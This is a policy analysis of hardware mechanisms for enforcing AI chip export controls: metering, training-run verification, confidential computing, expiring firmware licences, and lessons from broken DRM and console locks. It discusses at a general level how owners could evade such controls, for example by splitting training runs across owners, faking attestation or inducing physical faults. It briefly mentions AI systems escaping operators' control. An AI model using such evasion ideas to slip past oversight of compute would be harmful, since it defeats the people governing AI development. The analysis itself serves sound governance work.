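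O'Gara and colleagues therefore propose secure meters that the user cannot control, with totals that only go up and survive a loss of power. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 metering blocks that would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. Time is a bigger obstacle than chip area. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become widespread. The four-year figure may be too high if spread is measured by share of computing power. At the current rate of growth, metered chips would provide three-quarters of the total within 18 months if every new chip had a meter.

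Software can also guess what kind of work a chip is doing from signs such as power use, network traffic and how busy the processor is. Ansari reports that such software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. At that rate, a cloud company with 10,000 jobs a month would misjudge about 500 of them. That figure also comes from settings where users cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software on users who try to disguise their work.

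Training logs would give more detail. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Under a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari summarises, firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights and compute its fingerprint. Inspectors would collect these fingerprints from a sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training run.

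A verifier could test that account by repeating some of the work. Baker and colleagues describe one method, based on research by Jia and others. The verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training between each pair on trusted chips, and checks whether the result roughly matches the later snapshot.

Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, divided into 10,000 intervals, and has falsified 5% of the intervals. Rechecking 60 intervals at random would catch at least one of the false ones about 95% of the time. This would repeat only 0.6% of the work, which 100 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do in about 18 days. But if only one interval were false, the same sample would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues would therefore add tests that need less computation and cover every interval.

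Even a perfect match would show only that the declared training could have produced the declared results. The verifier also has to rule out that the developer invented a consistent record without doing the training. Baker and colleagues list many possible tests, but researchers have tried few of them in experiments, and it is unclear which combination would be enough.

Rechecking also requires shared infrastructure that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The developer must be confident that nobody will steal the model from it, and the verifier must be confident that nobody can tamper with the results.

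Logs and rechecks also cover only work that the owner declares. To expose missing declarations, Baker and colleagues suggest that chips sign a certificate for each job and keep a protected count of them. If a chip's count stood at 42 and the regulator had received only 41 certificates, one would be missing. The firmware would still have to check whether each certificate described its job correctly, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

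### A large training run seen from one chip

Even a perfect counter on one chip reveals little about a large training run, because developers spread such runs over thousands of chips. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, so about 3,250 of them would have to run for that long to reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Each chip's signed total would be 0.03% of the threshold. The totals would be the same if 3,250 universities had each used one chip for a small project. Adding up the totals for each owner would reveal the training run only if one owner had all the chips. If two companies in different countries each supplied half the chips, each company's total would be 5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold, although together they had trained a model that reached it.

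Owners can divide a run this way only if the chips can exchange data fast enough, but that is becoming less of an obstacle. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by leading companies' standards. For much larger runs, Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could work together, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

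A regulator would therefore need to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, so that whoever issues the keys knows how many chips are in the group. Some of the hardware for this now exists. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 left the links between GPUs unprotected and that its Blackwell successor encrypts them.

*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) tested a B300 system that can place up to eight GPUs in one protected group. The system's signed evidence lets a customer verify that the GPUs are in the protected mode, but it does not yet cover the software that manages the links between them or the settings that route data. A run on 3,250 chips would also appear as more than 400 such groups, and nothing in their reports would show that they belonged to the same run.

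Another approach is to account for all of an owner's chip-hours. Suppose an owner has 4,000 H100s, which provide 8.64 million chip-hours in 90 days, and verified records account for 95% of them. The remaining 432,000 chip-hours would be enough for about 6 × 10²³ operations at 40% of rated speed, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ at full speed. The higher figure is only 15% of the European threshold, so the owner could not have hidden a complete run at the threshold in those hours. An auditor doesn't need to know which chips were connected, but does need a full list of the owner's chips and reliable records for almost all of them. The auditor also needs similar accounts from other owners, since the missing hours might be part of a shared run.

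### Who confidential computing protects

Confidential computing was developed commercially for a different purpose. Nvidia markets it to companies that are reluctant to put personal data or valuable models in the cloud. For example, a hospital renting a GPU to analyse patient records might want to be sure that the cloud company's staff cannot read them. The hospital is the tenant, the cloud company is the host, and attestation lets the hospital check the machine before sending any data.

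According to Gu and colleagues, the design should keep the tenant's data safe even if a hostile host controls the server's operating system, changes the GPU's settings or removes the card. It does not cover sophisticated physical attacks on the chip, and it does not guarantee that the system will keep running, because a host can always switch it off.

These limits are sensible for the hospital, because a cloud company has little reason to take expensive chips apart to read a customer's data, and the hospital can rent another machine if one stops. Under export controls, however, the host is the suspect, and the chip's owner may want the report to be false or be content with no report at all.

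In 2025, academic teams showed that attackers with physical access can defeat current attestation on some server hardware. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for not planning any mitigations. But AMD has sometimes done more than its stated threat model requires, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from 2 December 2025 for a different problem that also requires physical access.

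The problem with Intel and AMD's CPUs also affects AI chips, because Nvidia's confidential computing works only together with the CPU's version. A verifier who cannot trust the CPU's report therefore has less reason to trust the whole system. The makers have not broken any promise to their customers, but a regulator who used the same products to check on their owners would be relying on them in the situation that the makers exclude.

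Confidential computing can also make a regulator's job harder. It prevents an honest cloud company from seeing what its customers run, so the company might miss a suspicious workload it would otherwise have noticed. The regulator would then depend even more on the chip's own report.

### The unsolved hardware problems

Baker and colleagues think the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, though they say existing features might be good enough. They list six problems. Some of the proposed answers below are theirs, and others come from O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a 2024 workshop with hardware-security researchers.

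| Problem | Example or consequence | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related features | Test existing components against owners with physical access (O'Gara) |
| Poor security practices | Chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products | Outside testing (Baker), and small, separate security modules that are easier to check (O'Gara) |
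| Performance competes with security | Protection can slow a chip or delay its launch | Put the monitoring in separate hardware (both) |
| Untrusted suppliers | The designer or factory could build in a hidden weakness | Publish the design and compare sample chips with it (Baker) |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building, power and network | Cameras (Baker) and sealed enclosures (both) |
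| Flaws that nobody can patch | Replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion | Vary the designs and replace chips regularly, so that one flaw affects fewer of them (O'Gara) |

Untrusted suppliers matter less for American export controls than for a treaty between the United States and China, which Baker and colleagues also had in mind. BIS would rely on American designers and mostly on TSMC's factories. Foreign buyers, however, might suspect the designer, for the reasons Nvidia's critics in China have given.

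Baker and colleagues' criticism that leading AI chips lack a section devoted entirely to security may be partly out of date, because Gu and colleagues describe a processor inside the H100 that Nvidia designed specifically for confidential computing. It is harder to judge from outside whether this processor is isolated well enough from the rest of the chip.

The incentives for finding flaws are also weak. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia had no programme to pay outsiders who found them, and that companies with such programmes seldom offered more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A single B300 server has sold for many times that in China. Someone who discovers a serious weakness could therefore earn far more by helping smugglers than by telling the manufacturer.

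To avoid relying on the AI chip, Baker and colleagues also consider measuring it from outside, with power sensors or devices that record data passing between servers. Data-centre owners could add some of these to existing machines, and engineers could design them for security instead of speed. But they show less about the chip's work. Storing everything sent over a fast connection would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so a recording device would have to take samples. It also couldn't read encrypted traffic without the keys.

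### How far each report can be trusted now

How much a regulator can trust a report depends on the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues sort owners into three levels: those who would spend little on cheating, those who would spend a lot but want to avoid being caught, and those who would spend a lot and don't mind being caught. A large cloud company that expects years of legitimate orders is usually at the first level. A reseller with a secret buyer might be at the second, and a laboratory in China that already has smuggled chips is at the third.

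| What the chip reports | Owner who would spend little on cheating | Owner who would cheat in secret | Owner who would cheat openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reliable | Useful while copying a key remains expensive | Doubtful |
| Firmware | Reliable, apart from false alarms | Useful alongside surprise inspections | Doubtful |
| Workload | Useful for limited checks | Not yet reliable | Not reliable |

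The first column has the most practical evidence behind it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already makes the first two checks on Blackwell chips, but its usage readings come from software on the owner's computer. Baker and colleagues mention a more ambitious trial, in which the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run private safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. All three wanted the trial to work, so it shows only what chips can report when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

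In the last column, identity and firmware are doubtful because CNAS saw weaknesses in the H100 and because later chips have had little public testing against physical attack. Workload reports are weaker still, because they depend on the same keys and firmware and on meters that users can now reset. Baker and colleagues also think complex mechanisms are more likely than simple ones to contain flaws that nobody can repair.

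Workload reports are more promising for rented chips than for smuggled ones. When an honest Malaysian data centre rents chips to a suspect Chinese customer, the customer has no physical access to them and can attack only through software, which existing security features handle better than physical attacks. However, an honest data centre can already work out from its billing records much of what BIS would want to know. Signed readings would add most where BIS has some doubts about the data centre but could still inspect the building for signs of tampering.

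### Open designs and paid attackers

Outsiders cannot judge these protections properly while most of the design is secret. Even after their experiments, Gu and colleagues could not be sure which of two processors in the H100 prepares the signed report, because Nvidia engineers named one in a talk and the company named the other in its patents. They think security is the same either way.

Nvidia would have to publish only part of the chip's design. Open designs already exist for the small security processors that start a chip and protect its keys, including OpenTitan and Caliptra. A hardware-security expert told Baker and colleagues that one laboratory does 90% of its test attacks on open systems because they are much easier to study. A laboratory would also have to confirm that the chips on sale matched the published design, by taking a few apart and examining them under a microscope.

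Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of secure monitoring devices, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms after a 2025 announcement. That totals at most $14.1 million, enough to buy about 470 H100s at $30,000 each. They suggest that once there are designs worth testing, NIST could run an international contest or intelligence agencies could carry out test attacks.

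Paying attackers to fake identity and firmware reports, as a location trial also requires, would show how much each false report costs. Workload reports need a blind trial as well. The organisers could run a mixture of jobs in several data centres, including some training runs that span more than one site, and give the verifiers only the signed readings. If the verifiers identified all 60 multi-site runs in a trial, they would probably miss fewer than 5% of similar runs in future. The organisers should then repeat the trial with users paid to disguise their work, and publish how many runs the verifiers missed and how many innocent jobs they flagged.

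## Whether a licence check can keep a diverted chip from working

A chip with firmware licensing would stop or slow down once its signed licence ran out, even if nobody knew it had been diverted. If nobody could bypass the check, a diverted chip would soon be worth very little. However, no working prototype is public, and a fault in the licensing system could halt lawful work in many countries at once.

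### From application to expiry

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a security module, a protected component on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. It would block the chip from operating unless the firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required a licence, the chip had a current one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically, much as companies renew licences for software. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simpler version that a firmware update could deliver:

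1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file that names the chip, the amount of work allowed and the licence's own number, and signs the file with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the file names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before.
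3. The chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down as the chip runs.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it has none, the owner has to apply again, and the regulator can refuse.

Each licence must name a specific chip, or an approved buyer with one chip could supply licences for thousands of diverted ones. The chip must also reject any licence it has already used, or a single approval would keep it running for ever. Both checks need memory that the owner can't easily alter, to store the chip's identity and a record of used licences. Public documents suggest that the H100 has such memory, but Petrie could not tell how much of it is free.

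The chip doesn't need an internet connection to receive a licence. If a data centre has no outside link, its owner could email the chips' identity numbers and carry the licences in on a storage device. A timed ping, by contrast, can't reach such a data centre.

Petrie would measure use in clock cycles, the chip's internal ticks, because they correspond closely to running time and every chip can count them. The sample licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough for just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. A regulator more interested in training runs could count arithmetic operations instead. Suppose a licence allows 10²¹ operations, and a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, which is about 40% of an H100's rated speed. The licence then lasts

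10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

A full licence of 10²¹ operations would last less than 12 days on a chip running at full speed, and would never run out on an idle chip. If a smuggler obtained 2,000 chips with full licences, the chips could together perform 2 × 10²⁴ operations before stopping, a fifth of the European Union's threshold for a model that poses systemic risk.

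### Short licences and long ones

Shorter licences reduce how much work a diverted chip can do, but they give honest owners less protection when the licensing service breaks down. The figures in the table are calculated for a three-day failure of the service, with licences that expire on evenly spread dates and owners who keep no spares.

| Licence length | Longest a diverted chip can run | Honest chips that stop during the failure |
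|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | All |
| 7 days | 7 days | 43% |
| 29 days | 29 days | 10% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 3% |

Early renewal makes the choice much easier. If owners renewed a seven-day licence at its halfway point, every chip would always have at least three and a half days left, so none would stop during the failure. A diverted chip could run for ten and a half days at most. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's later hardware design, also suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

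The table probably overstates the loss from smuggling, because in Petrie's firmware design a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. A chip unplugged and shipped to Shenzhen would arrive with no allowance left. It could run only if its new holder also had unused licences for it, so stockpiles of licences matter more than how long each licence lasts. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more.

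An honest owner who loses the allowance at every restart needs a new licence each time, which is a nuisance and could use up the chip's memory. If a chip had 60 spare bits of permanent memory and used one per licence, monthly licences would last five years, but an owner who restarted the chip every week would run out in 14 months. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence issued for that number. It would then need no record of old licences, but the owner would need a quick answer from the regulator after every restart.

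### Enforcement without an alarm

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner of a diverted chip controls what reaches it and can block an order to stop. The chip stops working unless someone renews its licence, whereas a location check relies on BIS to notice a missing reply, find the chip and persuade someone to act.

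This advantage depends on how carefully the regulator reviews renewals. Petrie notes that smugglers would have to file false licence applications, and the public cases suggest that some would be willing to. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe a front company with false leases and a friendly auditor. If the regulator renewed licences for anyone who had once been approved, that company could have kept renewing. Licensing therefore needs inspections, location checks or some other evidence that the chips are still where they should be. CNAS likewise recommends combining licences with a form of verification.

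Combining a licence check with a location check raises the cost of false alarms. In the earlier example of two million exported chips, 20,000 failed to respond for innocent reasons. Under a location check alone, those chips would keep working while investigators looked into them. If the regulator refused to renew the licence of any chip that failed to respond, up to 20,000 legitimately held chips would stop working. At a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour, their owners would lose as much as $960,000 a day, though some of the chips would have been switched off anyway. A grace period would reduce that loss, but it would also let diverted chips run for longer.

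Licensing does avoid one serious weakness of location checks. Someone who extracts a chip's key can use it to answer a location ping on the chip's behalf, but not to sign a licence. Licences are signed with the regulator's private key, and the chip needs only the matching public key, which isn't secret. The private key is easier to guard because the regulator holds it, but its theft would do far more damage, since the thief could issue valid licences for every chip that accepts licences signed with it. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes limiting the damage by using different keys for different batches of chips.

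### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a chip without a licence would drop to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely, so a smuggler would need 100 chips to do the work of one.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated gentler limits on an A100. Restricting parts of the chip's memory system while it ran language models cut performance by up to 80%. Shrinking the main shared cache, a store of recently used data, slowed the processing of a user's prompt but barely affected the writing of the answer. Adding a delay to the same cache slowed the writing of the answer but barely affected prompt processing. The circuits needed to impose these limits would be small, and the chip would settle at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, far less than a second.

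A partial limit would do less harm if a hospital's licence lapsed by mistake, but it would also do less to deter smuggling. In late November 2026, sellers in China were offering B300 servers for five to six times the US price. If buyers paid in proportion to speed, a server running at 20% of full speed would still sell for about the US price. A server running at 1% would sell for about a twentieth of the US price.

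Ma and colleagues studied finished models in use, so their results don't show how much the limits would slow training. They also assumed that nobody could alter the chip's hardware, even with physical access to it. That assumption is more reasonable for their main concern, an AI system that escapes its operators' control, than for a smuggler's customer with a laboratory.

### How strong the lock would have to be

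Petrie accepts that firmware licensing would be open to physical attack, but hopes that attacks would be too expensive and unreliable to repeat on thousands of chips. The expense needed to deter smugglers depends on the price of smuggled chips. In late 2025, a B300 server cost about $70,000 more in China than in the United States, or roughly $9,000 more for each of its eight chips. An attack that cost $20,000 per chip would have wiped out the profit. By late November 2026 the gap was as much as $350,000 per chip, and the same attack would have been a minor expense. A licence check that was secure enough when the chip was designed might therefore become worth breaking as enforcement made smuggled chips scarcer and more expensive.

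A flaw that works on every chip would be much worse. Rohlf's example is a memory error in the licensing code, which an attacker could find once and exploit everywhere at little cost.

*Embedded Off-Switches* tries to prevent this kind of failure with thousands of separate locks. Each would control a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. The design is meant to withstand a secret project with a $1 billion budget and, more ambitiously, a government. It would combine several types of lock, in case one type has a hidden flaw.

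The licence check is still a design on paper, and in April 2026 Ansari rated such off-switches as still needing research and development. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware version could reach chips within a year and that a hardware version would take two to four years. The firmware estimate assumed a willing manufacturer, so it may have been technically sound even though no manufacturer has publicly taken up the firmware version.

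### Whether the law should allow a chip to be disabled

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions. The CAIS Action Fund presents the absence of such mechanisms as one of the Act's strengths.

The Act forgoes substantial benefits by leaving out licence checks. A check that couldn't be bypassed would remove the buyer's reason to pay for a diverted chip, which a location check can't do. It could also make owners install security updates, because the regulator could refuse to license a chip with old firmware. The added assurance might lead BIS to approve exports to countries where it would otherwise fear diversion.

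A licensing system could also do great harm through a mistake or an abuse of power. *Embedded Off-Switches* acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. For two million chips at $30,000 each, that would be $60 billion of hardware. Backup copies in several countries would make this unlikely. Several regulators could also share the power to sign, to protect against theft. If six of nine had to sign each licence, a thief would need six keys, but any four regulators could stop every renewal.

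Foreign governments may object even if the system never fails. Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept another country having the power to switch off their computers. Some advocates also want to use licensing for more than preventing smuggling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a pause button that governments could use to halt large-scale AI development. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licences broadly if a frontier AI system proved very dangerous. A buyer in Riyadh or Paris could reasonably conclude that its licence might not be renewed even if it followed the rules.

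CNAS says licensing need not allow shutdown at will. That is true of a 29-day licence, since the regulator can't stop the chip before the licence runs out. With a one-day licence, the regulator's power is little different in practice from being able to shut the chip down at will.

It may make sense to leave licence checks out of a worldwide mandate and offer them to buyers whom BIS would otherwise refuse. A company that can't get any chips without a licence check loses nothing by accepting one. CNAS recommends a similar staged approach, starting with a firmware licence as an extra precaution on exports already planned for countries with a high risk of diversion. But the buyers BIS trusts least are the most likely to attack the check, so sending them many chips before anyone has tested it would be unwise.

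### Nvidia's mining limiter and Intel's paid features

The closest precedent for a licence check on a graphics processor is Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, when miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia announced that the new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, without slowing games.

The first version of the limiter lasted only weeks. In March, Nvidia accidentally released a test version of its driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, and this version removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia put a revised limiter on later cards that spring. Independent programmers recovered part of the lost speed within months, and by May 2022 mining software ran at full speed on most of those cards. Ethereum ended mining that September, which removed the main reason for the limiter.

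Nvidia's own mistake is the most relevant part of this history for data-centre chips, because a licence check also depends on every firmware version the manufacturer signs. Petrie warns that if one release has a flaw, anyone holding a chip that hasn't been updated past that release can exploit it indefinitely. The holder of a diverted chip would have good reason not to install the corrected version, and refusing to renew the licence doesn't help if the flaw lets the chip run without one.

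In other ways a licence check has an easier task. Petrie thinks it would probably be simpler to build than the limiter, because it only has to count and doesn't have to distinguish mining from games. A security module could also be harder to reach than a driver on the owner's computer. But the miners were mostly hobbyists and small businesses, and each card they unlocked was worth far less than a B300. A government or a large company could spend much more on defeating a licence check. The limiter's short life is therefore a warning about consumer software, but weak evidence of how long purpose-built hardware would last.

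Processor makers also use licences to sell features. Ansari reports that RAND compared its licensing proposal to Intel On Demand, which lets customers pay to activate functions already built into some server processors. According to CNAS, some companies offer operating licences that let them remotely deactivate certain features.

These products show that a processor can check a licence in ordinary commercial use without making customers' machines unreliable. They are weaker evidence that the check is secure. A company that buys server processors from Intel usually wants support and future supplies, and would risk both by stealing an optional feature. The holder of a smuggled chip has no such relationship to protect, and would gain the use of the whole chip. Intel's processors also keep working without the optional features, so a fault in its licensing system would do much less damage than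 a fault in a licence the whole chip needs to run.

### What a prototype would have to show

A trial with honest owners could measure how often the system stops chips by mistake. Running 1,000 chips for 90 days would give 2.16 million chip-hours. Losing 216 of those hours to faulty licences would be a loss of 0.01%, probably less than owners lose to ordinary breakdowns. The organisers should also shut down the licensing service without warning, first for three days and then for a week, to test whether the reserves and backup channels work.

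Testing against hostile owners would require paid attackers with their own chips. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips. Petrie suggests that manufacturers pay the rewards, or that the government relax export controls on the chips if nobody finds a serious flaw. He mentions a $20 million government cybersecurity contest as a model. At the highest prices in late November, $20 million would have bought about six B300 servers in China, so smugglers might pay more than that for a method that worked on every chip.

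As in a location trial, the most important result would be the cost of defeating the lock on each chip after the first. If that cost stayed above $350,000, smuggling would be unprofitable even at the November prices. The lock would not have stopped smuggling even at the prices of late 2025 if the cost was under $9,000. The organisers should also release firmware with a deliberate flaw, issue a fix, and measure how many chips they could still protect if the owners refused to install it.

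The Chip Security Act could produce some of this evidence even though it doesn't call for licensing. The June text, Huizenga's amendment, would require Commerce to assess possible improvements to chip security within two years of enactment and then annually for three years. Each assessment would include an estimate of the cost of defeating the methods at scale. If the bill becomes law this month, the first estimate would be due by the end of 2028.

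## What copy protection and game consoles show

For three decades, film studios, satellite broadcasters and console makers have sold devices with locks meant to withstand tampering by customers. Eight of the best-known locks failed, the first to fail lasting only months and the longest-lasting more than twelve years. An AI chip that checks a licence or signs a location report would also have to withstand tampering by its owner, so these cases are the best public evidence of how long such controls might last.

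### The argument that owners always win

Two researchers who study consoles explain in Help Net Security's *Inside console security* that console makers design their security mainly to keep the user out. Film studios do much the same with digital rights management (DRM), and Rohlf compares controls on AI chips to DRM.

Many people in computer security think such locks are hopeless. *The Power of Physical Access* (Trent, 2019) argues that console protections always fail against people who can handle the hardware, even people with "little to no funding". *Breaking the console*, Prado's history of the subject, says that every lock ever invented has met someone determined to pick it. Microsoft once published ten "immutable laws" of security, one of which says that a computer stops being yours once an attacker can handle it freely. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides,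 quotes this law and adds "We aspire to do more".

The argument has four steps:

1. The owner has the device and can work on it in private.
2. The device contains a secret, such as a key, that the lock depends on.
3. A determined owner can get the secret out.
4. Therefore every lock of this kind fails.

### Eight locks and how long they lasted

The times in the table run from the first sale to the first publicly known defeat. They are approximate because people disagree about what counts as a defeat.

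| Lock | First sold | Time until public defeat | Kind of failure | Could the maker repair units already sold? | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV satellite cards | 1994 | About 2 years | Design errors, physical faults | Yes, by posting new cards | Disabled pirate cards, replaced the rest, sued users |
| DVD encryption | 1996 | 3 years | Design error, leaked key | No | Lawsuits, and a stronger system for Blu-ray |
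| HDCP (video cables) | 2000 | 10 years | Design error, leaked master key | No | A new version, and threats of lawsuits |
| Xbox | 2001 | 6 months | Design errors, leaked key | No | A new key and a new check, both of which failed |
| Blu-ray encryption | 2006 | 7 months | Leaked keys | Partly | Revoked the keys, after which new ones leaked |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Design error, leaked key | Partly | Software updates, bans and a lawsuit |
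| Xbox One | 2013 | 12 years | Physical fault | No | Had already strengthened a later model |
| Nintendo Switch | 2017 | 13 months | Flaw in permanent start-up code | No | A corrected chip, bans and lawsuits |

Half of these locks fell within about two years, and five of the eight within three.

DVD encryption used short keys, partly because US export rules then restricted strong encryption. In October 1999 three programmers released DeCSS, a small program that decrypted the films. The studios sued a magazine that had posted it, and in August 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered the magazine to take it down. He compared the program's spread to an epidemic that passes from person to person, so finding the first case does little to stop it.

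Blu-ray's designers gave players keys that could be revoked if they leaked, which would stop those players from playing new discs. Hackers still published the first keys within months. The industry revoked them in April 2007, but a replacement key leaked in May, about a week before the first discs that used it reached the shops. Revoking a leaked key protected later discs, but discs already on sale could still be decrypted with it.

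HDCP encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. In 2001, five academic researchers warned that its design would let someone with the keys of a few dozen devices work out the master key behind all of them. The master key did not appear online until September 2010, when Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. The nine-year delay is weak evidence that HDCP was hard to break, because pirates could already copy films from discs and few of them needed to break it. An on-chip control could seem secure for the same reason while Chinese companies were renting AI chips or using older ones without the control.

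Satellite broadcasters had an advantage over the others because they kept their secrets on a removable card. DirecTV disabled many pirate cards by satellite in January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, and later mailed stronger cards to its customers. Customers who didn't install the new card eventually lost the picture.

### Design mistakes in the first consoles

*SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) reviews more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concludes that better design and careful engineering would have prevented most of them. The first Xbox is one of its main examples. Microsoft left a secret poorly protected to save the cost of a custom processor. It assumed that amateurs lacked the equipment to find the secret and that nobody with better equipment would want to. Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at MIT, published the secret in 2002.

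Microsoft then changed the key and tried to repair the faulty check, but these quick fixes left the console as open as before. The new key was no safer because the hardware around it was the same, and the repaired check had a different error.

The Xbox 360, released in 2005, had a custom processor and much stronger encryption, but attackers still found errors in its software and its disc drive. Microsoft revised the hardware for years. Harrison and colleagues describe how attackers had to adapt their methods to different versions of the circuit board and found no way to defeat the last one. The revisions did not protect the millions of earlier consoles already in people's homes.

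The security of Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted four years, but the first years may not have been much of a test. Until April 2010, owners of the original model could install the Linux operating system and run their own programs. The hackers who exposed Sony's design error that December argued that the security had lasted so long because people like them had little reason to attack it. It lasted about nine months after Sony removed Linux.

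The Nintendo Switch is a closer comparison for AI chips because Nvidia designed its main processor. That processor had a flaw in code that the factory writes permanently into the chip, so a software update couldn't correct it. Nintendo had sold about 18 million consoles by March 2018, just before the flaw became public. It then switched to a corrected chip and has now sold more than 150 million consoles in total, so about one in eight has the flaw. The Switch did have modern protections. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes signed start-up software and a separate security processor, which it calls "somewhat useful". A mobile chip from 2015 is a poor guide to the quality of Nvidia's current designs, but it shows how one mistake in silicon can affect every unit made before the correction.

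### Xbox One and the defeat of 2026

Microsoft designed the Xbox One's security with AMD, which also makes AI chips. One of the designers, Chen (2019), said in the summary of the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that nobody had managed it on the Xbox One in almost six years. He said the same of Sony's PlayStation 4, but by early 2018 people were running copied games on PlayStation 4s with out-of-date software.

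Microsoft designed the console on the assumption that its owner was the attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of another talk by Chen, reports that Microsoft trusted only the main processor and treated the memory, the drives and every exposed connection on the board as if the owner controlled them. Changing the inside of a modern chip requires costly equipment, and Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600.

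A separate security processor within the main chip handled all the console's secrets, and no other part of the chip could read them. Games, system functions and drivers ran in separate compartments with different encryption keys, so a flaw in one did not expose the others. Microsoft could also replace each layer of software, according to the summary of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the talk that announced the hack. An attacker who broke one version still could not decrypt or run later ones. Only the small start-up program in the security processor was permanent.

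At the RE//verse conference in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could defeat that program by inducing a physical fault. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* reports that nobody had previously defeated the start-up code. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, quotes an account that describes the attack as a complete compromise that reaches the security processor and that Microsoft cannot patch.

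The Xbox One's long resistance to hacking has ended, but only for the original model. According to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*, the attack is too complex for widespread use and will help research more than piracy. Weston says Microsoft had added protection against physical faults to the Xbox One X, a 2017 model. Microsoft had stopped making Xbox One consoles by the end of 2020, more than five years before the lock was broken.

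Good engineering was only part of the reason. From 2016 Microsoft let owners turn an ordinary console into a development machine for a small fee, which gave hobbyists a lawful way to run their own programs. Many of the console's games also came out on PCs, where pirates had easier targets. There were still smaller defeats. In 2024, for example, a hacker published a flaw in the part of the software that runs apps. It did not unlock games, and Microsoft fixed it.

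The $600 target probably discouraged people who just wanted free games, but it didn't stop a researcher who was interested in the problem for its own sake. A cost barrier can therefore prevent mass circumvention without preventing someone from defeating the protection in the first place.

### What survives of the argument

Owners have the device, but the maker may keep something it needs. A pirated satellite card is useless once the broadcaster changes its keys, and an old Blu-ray player needs new keys to play new films. An AI chip, by contrast, can do useful calculations for years without anything new from Nvidia. Location checks would not change this, but firmware licensing would, because the chip would need a new licence every few weeks.

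Only some locks require the device to contain a secret. A DVD player must hold a secret key because it has to decrypt the film, whereas a chip that checks licences needs only the regulator's public key, which anyone may read. Such a lock can still fail with no secret key to steal, if the owner can make the device ignore the check. Gaasedelen got past the Xbox One's start-up checks first and reached its secrets afterwards.

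Someone eventually broke each of the eight locks. But "a determined owner" covers both a student with modest equipment and a specialist who had to build new tools to study one console. The longest-lived lock in the table lasted about 25 times as long as the shortest-lived. The argument doesn't account for that difference, although a buyer of smuggled chips or an official who approves exports would want to know how long a lock lasts.

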